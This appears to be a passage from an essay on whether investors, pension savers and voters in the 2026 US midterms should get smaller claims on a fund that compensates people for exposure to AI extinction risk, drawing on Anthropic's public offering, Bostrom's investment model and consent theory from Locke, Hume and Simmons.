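The warning does weaken investors' complaints about losses on their shares. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus misled them or left out something important, and they can recover roughly what they lost on the shares. Suppose a buyer pays $996 for 12 shares and loses $756 when an accident at Anthropic cuts the price to $20 a share. She might have a case if Anthropic hadn't disclosed the possibility of such an accident. Because it did, she probably has no case, much like the investors in Dorfman's example who cannot complain when their portfolios collapse.

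Her exposure claim does not depend on the $756. If she had spent the $996 on a bicycle, AI would endanger her just as much, and her claim would still be worth $100,000.

American bankruptcy law treats people's losses as investors differently from their other losses. Under section 510(b) of the Bankruptcy Code, someone who seeks damages over the purchase or sale of a bankrupt company's common stock ranks with shareholders, behind all creditors. The usual justification is that shareholders accepted the risk of losing their money in return for the profits, while creditors lent on the understanding that shareholders would lose first.

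Now suppose the company's truck hit two pedestrians before the bankruptcy, and each has a $1 million claim for broken bones. One of them also owns shares and claims another $50,000 because the prospectus misled her. The company has $1 million left and no other creditors. Section 510(b) puts her claim about the shares last, but her injury claim ranks equally with the other pedestrian's. Each pedestrian therefore gets $500,000 for their injuries, and the shareholder gets nothing for the misleading prospectus. An exposure claim is like the injury claim because people can have one without buying shares.

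Knowing about a risk does little by itself to weaken a claim to compensation, even if a developer points out that Anthropic's shareholders had 93 pages of warnings and the pedestrian had no warning about the truck. Nobody would reduce the compensation of a journalist who read the whole prospectus and bought no shares. The developer therefore has to argue that buying shares means accepting the risk, but most people buy shares because they expect to make money, and someone who hates the risk from AI can still expect Anthropic's profits to grow.

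An investor who presses a developer to release models faster has a weaker claim. He resembles a passenger who urges the driver to speed, so the consent view has some force against him. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how Anthropic has insulated itself from investor pressure, so he would have trouble speeding up releases there.

### Whether a lower share price pays for the danger

Investors are normally compensated for the risks disclosed in a prospectus, because those risks lower the share price. For example, if a share has a 90% chance of being worth $100 next year and a 10% chance of being worthless because the company lost a lawsuit, a buyer who cares only about the average outcome would pay $90, ignoring interest. The $10 discount compensates her for that risk, so she can't fairly ask for more compensation if the company loses.

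Unlike the lawsuit, the risk of extinction gives the buyer no reason to demand a discount on the share. If there were a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, she could keep her money in the bank instead, but it would be just as useless to her there if she died. The risk makes the share and the bank account worse by the same amount. The commentary on thezvi makes a similar point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

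So a lower share price probably hasn't compensated a shareholder for the risk of extinction. Buyers would want a discount for the risk of a smaller catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that ruined Anthropic, because other companies would survive it. But that discount would cover only the money she might lose on her shares. If the same attack shut down a hospital while she was a patient there, she would have a separate claim for the harm she suffered.

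### Whose money reaches the developer

Shareholders who haven't accepted the risk may still have helped fund it. How much they helped depends on where their money went, and on the complicity view, how much control they had would also matter.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and Financial Express reports that each will have another 1.6% through personal holdings. Together they will have about 61%. If retail investors bought all 196 million shares available to them and voted as a bloc, they would have about 1.3%. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that buyers of its ordinary Class A shares cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders can't elect a majority of the board.

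A venture investor may make a real difference to a company by investing when it has few other backers. Investors also lend a company their reputations. If people who worry about AI risk back a new developer, engineers who share their worries may be more willing to work there. An investor could argue that someone else would have invested instead. That may be true if the founders are famous and false if they are unknown, so a compensation fund would have to look at the particular investment.

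Buyers in a public offering also supply new money, though not all of it reaches the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company receives nothing from shares that existing holders sell. The founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares each. At $83 a share, those sales would together come to nearly $2 billion, or about 2.4% of the $81.3 billion offering. Six technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, which brought the total to $107.3 billion.

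The earlier formula for a group's responsibility can be adapted to money. If the group bears a share *s* of the responsibility for the risk, its members together owe *s* × $800 trillion. An investor who supplied *m* of the group's total *M* then owes

*s* × $800 trillion × (*m*/*M*).

Suppose the $107.3 billion is responsible for 0.1% of the risk, ignoring the part that went to the founders. Every dollar invested then adds about $7.46 to what the investor owes. Someone who bought ten shares for $830 would lose about $6,200 of her $100,000 claim, and someone who bought about 160 shares would lose all of it. Partial reductions are easier to get for investors than for users and employees, because people can invest any amount. But nobody knows *s*, and a tenfold error would turn the loss of $6,200 into $620 or $62,000.

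The formula also assumes that each dollar has the average effect. Investors as a group clearly affected how much Anthropic raised. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, or about $61 billion at the middle of that range, and strong demand let it raise $20 billion more. But the first trade on the exchange was at $111.50, about a third above the $83 offering price, so many other people would gladly have bought a small investor's ten shares if she hadn't. Like the customer who buys one of Richard's T-shirts, she can be nearly certain that her purchase didn't change the total.

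She could add that Anthropic didn't urgently need the money. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and $69.8 billion of its commitments were due within 12 months. That excuse gets weaker over time, because its commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure.

A person who bought at $111.50 on the first day paid the seller rather than the company. The seller was perhaps an employee, since staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings immediately. A higher share price helps Anthropic later, because it can raise the same amount by issuing fewer shares and its stock becomes more attractive to recruits. But a $1,000 purchase will hardly move the share price of a company worth $1.1 trillion.

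The same reasoning applies to selling. An investor who sells her shares out of fear takes no money from Anthropic, and the new owner may care less about safety. Refusing to buy new shares could be a useful protest if enough people joined in, but selling existing ones mostly changes who owns them. A fund that restored people's claims when they sold would therefore be rewarding them for very little.

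### Shares that people never picked

Someone who saves through a pension fund makes even less of a decision to hold the shares. Many employers enrol their workers in a pension by default, and the fund then buys whatever is in a stock market index. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, after 15 trading days. If it were added, funds that track the index would have to buy its shares whatever their managers thought about AI. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, also expects Americans to gain exposure to the company over time through index funds and 401(k) workplace pensions.

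She may have owned a little of Anthropic through index funds before it went public, because Amazon and Google each hold stakes in it worth more than $100 billion at $83 a share, and both are among the largest companies in ordinary index funds. To avoid frontier AI altogether, she would have to sell those companies too, along with Microsoft and probably Nvidia. She would have to give up a cheap, diversified fund and choose shares herself, which most financial advisers would advise against.

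The fund manager, not the saver, receives the prospectus containing the warning. He has a duty to look after her savings, but she never authorised him to accept a risk to her life. If a broker could accept that risk for her by buying 12 shares on her behalf, he could also accept it for a child whose grandparents had opened an investment account in the child's name.

The amounts are usually small as well. If a saver has $30,000 in a fund with 1% of its money in Anthropic, her stake is worth $300. Most shares belong to much richer people. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the top 1% of Americans own 54% of US public equities, compared with about 35% of all wealth. A compensation fund that reduced the claims of major backers of AI could exempt nearly everyone with an ordinary pension and still cover most of the money invested.

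### Shareholders pay for the compensation too

In the earlier example, developers worth $8 trillion paid for a $1 trillion fund, so each shareholder lost 12.5% of the value of her shares and received $125 like everyone else.

The table applies this to three shareholders at $83 a share. The last is Dario Amodei, who would have 237,259,602 shares after the offering, according to Financial Express. The figures exclude what he would pay to exercise his options.

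| Shareholder | Value of shares | Cost to the shareholder | Payment from the fund | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver with a $300 stake | $300 | $37.50 | $125 | Gains $87.50 |
| Buyer of 100 shares | $8,300 | $1,037.50 | $125 | Loses $912.50 |
| Dario Amodei | $19.7 billion | $2.46 billion | $125 | Loses $2.46 billion |

Equal payments already take a great deal from the founder, Amodei, and leave the saver better off. If the fund also excluded shareholders, Amodei would lose another $125, which he wouldn't notice. The saver would pay $37.50 towards other people's compensation and get nothing for the danger to herself, even though she may not know she owns the shares.

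The burden doesn't always fall on the people who financed the risk. If Anthropic announced tomorrow that it would pay compensation, and its share price fell by 12.5%, from $83 to about $72.63, everyone who held shares at that moment would lose, including someone who had bought them the day before. A person who bought afterwards would bear none of the cost, because she would pay the lower price. A venture investor who had sold all his shares the previous month would also bear none of it, and would keep his profit. Developers could reduce this unfairness by promising compensation early, before their first backers sell. Anthropic's founders and largest holders can't sell most of their remaining shares for up to a year after the listing, so they would bear some of the cost of a promise made in that period.

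Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested. If the courts somehow held Anthropic liable for its share of $800 trillion, its stock would become worthless, but its shareholders wouldn't owe the rest. Insurance might not cover it either, as Anthropic has warned. The people at risk, including the saver, would bear whatever the company couldn't pay.

People who bought Anthropic shares have less reason than the owners of most companies to object that compensation gives their money to strangers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against other aims. The cover of its filing lists "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" as one of these aims. This doesn't oblige Anthropic to pay the farmer anything, but buyers knew that the company was supposed to consider people like him.

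### Rewarding the people who took the risk

Bostrom would like many more people to own shares in AI developers. Under his Open Global Investment model, companies would develop artificial general intelligence within a framework that governments set, and investors worldwide could buy shares directly or through pension and sovereign wealth funds. He thinks this would be fairer than a project run by the US government, because the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States would have no share in such a project.

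Bostrom supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and at about 0.96 for a project that divided its benefits equally among Americans only. Equal claims for exposure to the risk would have a coefficient of 0, so selling shares to anyone who can afford them is a poor substitute for compensation. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more.

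Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, objected that the model would reward the leaders and early investors of AI companies for increasing existential risk. *open global investment comparisons and critique* attributes the objection to him and summarises Bostrom's reply. Dai has said that he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, because he didn't want to contribute to the risk or appear to endorse the company. Anthropic is now worth about 1,100 times as much. An early investor's stake will have grown by less than that, because the company has since issued new shares, but Dai still gave up far more than most people who refuse to use a chatbot.

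Bostrom replied that society doesn't currently tax people for increasing existential risk, and that it might be bad to punish them afterwards for responding to the incentives they had. He thought moral praise and blame were better suited to the purpose. He also accepted higher taxes on the winners, as long as rates didn't approach 100%. His example, which he didn't offer as a worked-out policy, was an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of GDP. This wouldn't apply to any of Anthropic's founders, whose holdings are worth around $20 billion each at $83 a share.

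His reply is more convincing as a defence of early investors' property than as an objection to exposure claims. Compensation doesn't have to be a punishment. The owner of the ship that damaged the dock had to pay, although nobody wanted to deter captains from staying in port during storms. Announcing the rule now would also resolve the worry about changing the rules afterwards. People who then bought shares would know that part of any windfall belonged to everyone whose life the company had put at risk.

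A compensation scheme might still conflict with another part of the model. Bostrom wants governments to promise not to nationalise AI companies or impose confiscatory or specially punitive taxes on them, so that powerful investors have a reason to support the arrangement. Investors could see a compulsory payment of $1 trillion as a breach of that promise. But the payment would be 12.5% of the companies' assumed value, which is well short of confiscation, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued in 2018 that people who share the risk should share the benefits.

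He also suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest. The girl in Azerbaijan might then own a small part of Anthropic through a national fund. If holding shares counted as accepting the risk, she would lose some of her exposure claim because her government had tried to get her a share of the profits.

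## Voters: does supporting a policy give up a claim?

The voter only helped elect a government that lets AI developers move quickly. She has not paid a developer, worked for one or read a prospectus. But elections are how a country permits things that some of its people dislike, so a developer could argue that the majority allowed it to take the risk and that she, as part of that majority, has no complaint.

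### Permission and payment

Voting for a government doesn't necessarily mean giving up a claim to compensation, even if the election gives that government the right to let companies endanger everyone, including the people who voted against it.

Suppose a town votes to let a railway through, and the line takes a strip of land from two gardens. One owner voted for the railway and the other voted against it. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, with no exception for owners who supported the project. The vote approved the railway without deciding that the land would be free. The first owner may have voted yes because she knew she would be paid.

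Similarly, a voter can support fast AI development on the understanding that developers will compensate the people they put at risk. She would then keep her claim to compensation even if voters gave the democratic consent that Häggström calls for.

A referendum could ask voters to decide both matters at once by proposing that developers may train any model they like and owe nobody compensation for the danger. If it passed, supporters could hardly complain about getting nothing, while opponents still could. But the new law would end both groups' claims, so even this referendum wouldn't produce a fund that paid opponents more than supporters.

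### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people form a political society by consent and agree to accept the majority's decisions. Since few people remember agreeing to this, he added tacit consent, which a person gives by owning land in a country or merely travelling on its roads. If tacit consent counts as accepting the risk from AI, an American farmer who drives to market has accepted it too, so the voter's claim is no weaker than the farmer's.

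Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off. The man's staying on board does not show that he freely accepts the captain's rule. The voter's position is worse than the peasant's in one respect, because moving to another country would not protect the voter from extinction.

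People choose to vote, so voting looks more like consent than continuing to live in a country does. But the philosopher A. John Simmons (not the legal scholar Simons) sets a demanding test for consent. According to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, he defines consenting as giving someone a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. He describes promises, contracts and authorisations as "deliberate, voluntary acts whose understood purpose is to change the structure of rights".

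A vote for a member of Congress hardly passes this test as a waiver of an exposure claim, because its understood purpose is to choose who holds the seat. Suppose the man on Hume's ship wakes up, and the captain lets the passengers vote on two routes, both through ice. If he votes for the faster one, he has expressed a preference between the routes, but he hasn't agreed to be aboard or given up a claim to compensation.

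In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons accepts that consent can bind the people who give it, but doubts that it can explain the obligations of citizens in general. In *Obligation, political* (2019), he notes that actual political societies don't appear to be voluntary associations.

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke against this criticism. On his reading, people expressly consent to join a political society mainly by seeking to vote, and tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that evidence can overturn. This gives elections more authority, since anyone who registers to vote has agreed to a process they might lose. But it doesn't help the developer argue that a voter who supported the pro-AI candidate has a weaker claim, because her neighbour who registered and voted against that candidate consented in the same way.

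### Whether citizens answer for their state

A developer might instead argue that voters share responsibility for what their government allows. In *In Our Name* (2012), the political theorist Eric Beerbohm argues that citizens of a democracy can be complicit in the wrongs of their representatives. A voter who knowingly helps elect someone who promises to scrap AI safety rules could plausibly be complicit in this way.

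Other versions of the view depend less on how a person votes. Anna Stilz argues in *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011) that citizens of a democratic state that protects their basic rights can owe a share of the cost of repairing the harm it does, even if they aren't to blame. Avia Pasternak argues in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021) that people may have to share the costs of their state's wrongdoing if they intentionally take part in it as a state, including costs from policies they opposed.

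Holly Lawford-Smith disagrees in *Not in Their Name* (2019). She thinks the state is made up of the government and the people who work for it, so ordinary citizens aren't part of it and aren't culpable for what it does. On this view, the voter chose between candidates for an organisation she doesn't belong to. The voter could still be responsible for her own vote, but that is a very small contribution.

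If Stilz or Pasternak is right, citizens could lose their whole claims even if they had opposed AI. The earlier calculation showed that this happens when a group's share of responsibility equals its share of humanity. Americans make up about 4.2% of humanity, so if they were jointly responsible for 4.2% of the risk, and the fund divided that responsibility equally among them, every American would get nothing. That would include the farmer, if he lived in Kansas, and a woman who had spent ten years campaigning against AI.

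That would be a strange way to treat the campaigner, and neither theory requires it. A country usually pays its debts out of taxes, without cancelling what other people owe its citizens. If the US government is partly responsible for the risk, it could pay its share into the fund, and American taxpayers would bear the cost according to their incomes, however they had voted.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

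The American elections of 3 November 2026 are a good test of what a vote can show about a voter's views on AI, because people in the industry spent so much on them. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules and counts Anthropic's chief executive among its donors, spent more than $63 million.

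Little of this money was spent on voters in close general-election races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Of that, $21.3 million went to one New York race, where Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI regulation law, lost. By late October, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

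Candidates talked more about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents.

Most voters disliked AI, but few voted mainly because of it. In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 voters, about six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society, and about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). When the pollsters asked for the single most important issue, 39% chose the economy, 32% the state of democracy and 14% immigration, according to early results in Estado de Minas' *Economia e democracia foram os temas mais importantes para americanos nas eleições* (2026). Mills' *AI barely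 drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that AI came last, at 1%, when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, ranked what drove people's votes.

The gap between a quarter and 1% probably comes from the questions, since respondents could call several things crucial but give only one main reason.

Neither figure leaves many people who voted for a candidate because they wanted faster AI. Suppose a pro-AI candidate wins half the vote, and people who care about AI have the same opinions of it as everyone else. Then about four in ten of them don't expect it to do more harm than good. Even if all of those people voted for the pro-AI candidate, they would make up

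(1% × 0.4) / 50% = 0.8%

of the candidate's voters on Cygnal's figure. On the AP figure, they would make up (25% × 0.4) / 50% = 20%. A fund that reduced the claims of everyone who voted for this candidate would therefore be wrong about the motives of at least four in five of them, and perhaps of more than 99%.

### Candidates who come as a package

A voter can't choose one candidate's tax policy and another's AI policy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre built in their area but still voted mostly for Republican candidates. Many people were also voting against someone, with 43% saying that opposition to President Trump was a reason for their vote, according to Estado de Minas.

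It can be hard to tell which candidate was pro-AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*), but he still lost. Someone who voted for him in November might have liked the first position, the second or neither.

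Even with polls of thousands of people, professional analysts can't agree on why people voted as they did. Morris (2026), in *ICE cost Republicans more votes than inflation did in 2026*, argues against those who attribute the result almost entirely to prices or the war with Iran, and gives more weight to immigration and corruption. A compensation fund would have a harder task, because it would have to determine why each individual voted as they did.

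Ballot measures avoid the package problem because each covers a single issue. Voters sided against data centre development in 40 of 41 local measures. According to Mills, they approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement for data centres and other developments.

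Even these votes are weak evidence of voters' views on extinction. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Supporters presumably had local reasons too. A man in Harwood who supports a data centre because he wants the tax revenue for a new school hasn't accepted a 1% chance of death.

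A voter who backs a candidate for promising to scrap safety rules is still an exception, like a passenger who urges the driver to speed. But even this voter would waive her claim only by stating that she wanted no compensation, and that statement would count just as much if she hadn't voted.

### What the secret ballot prevents

A fund could not identify this voter from election records, because American officials record who voted but not whom they chose. Some states also record party registration, but that is a poor guide to which policies a person supports, since most Republicans don't want a data centre nearby. If the fund asked people how they voted, they could lie to get compensation.

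Reducing people's compensation because of how they voted would work much like the bribes and threats that the secret ballot protects them from. Suppose a fund announced before an election that supporters of pro-AI candidates would get $62.50 and everyone else would get $125. The fund would be offering $62.50 for an anti-AI vote. American law forbids paying people for their votes, and few opponents of AI would defend a developer that paid for pro-AI votes.

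Reducing people's compensation because of how they voted would give them a reason, in later elections, to protect their own payments instead of asking which policy was best for the country. Some voters may sincerely believe that AI will cure diseases, or that if the United States slowed down, a more reckless country would take the lead. They might be badly wrong, but elections don't work if individual voters have to pay for their mistakes.

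The farmer would gain very little from excluding these voters. If 60 million Americans had voted for pro-AI candidates and the $1 trillion fund could exclude them all, everyone else's payment would rise by about 94 cents.

Large political donors are easier to identify than voters, because campaign finance records list them, and they can direct their money at AI policy alone. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million and dropped a plan to give the same again after OpenAI employees objected. On the complicity view, a donation like that weakens a claim far more than a vote does. But a fund that penalised donors for seeking looser rules would face demands to reward Public First's donors for seeking stricter ones. The fund would do better to stay out of politics and leave governments to tax what large donors gain from AI.

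People outside the United States couldn't vote in its elections. This gives them a strong complaint against the US government and the developers, but no more reason to single out a voter who supported the winning side than one who supported the losing side.

### Towns that agree to take a hazard

The American compensation rules for reactor accidents and nuclear weapons tests don't take votes into account either. Support may even be a reason to pay people. Governments that need somewhere to bury nuclear waste, for example, sometimes look for a willing town and offer it money or jobs. Suppose a town of 10,000 adults votes by 6,000 to 4,000 to take the waste in return for $50 million. Nobody would say the 6,000 had forfeited their share by voting yes, because the money was part of the deal they voted for. The 4,000 might deserve more sympathy because they were outvoted, but if the town spent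 the money on a school, both groups could use it.

A town can avoid the danger by refusing the waste, so it can bargain for a good price. American voters were offered no such deal in 2026. A candidate could offer one by promising fast AI development and payments from the windfall to everyone that development endangers. A vote for that candidate would be some evidence that the voter accepted the risk, and equally good evidence that she expected payment for it.
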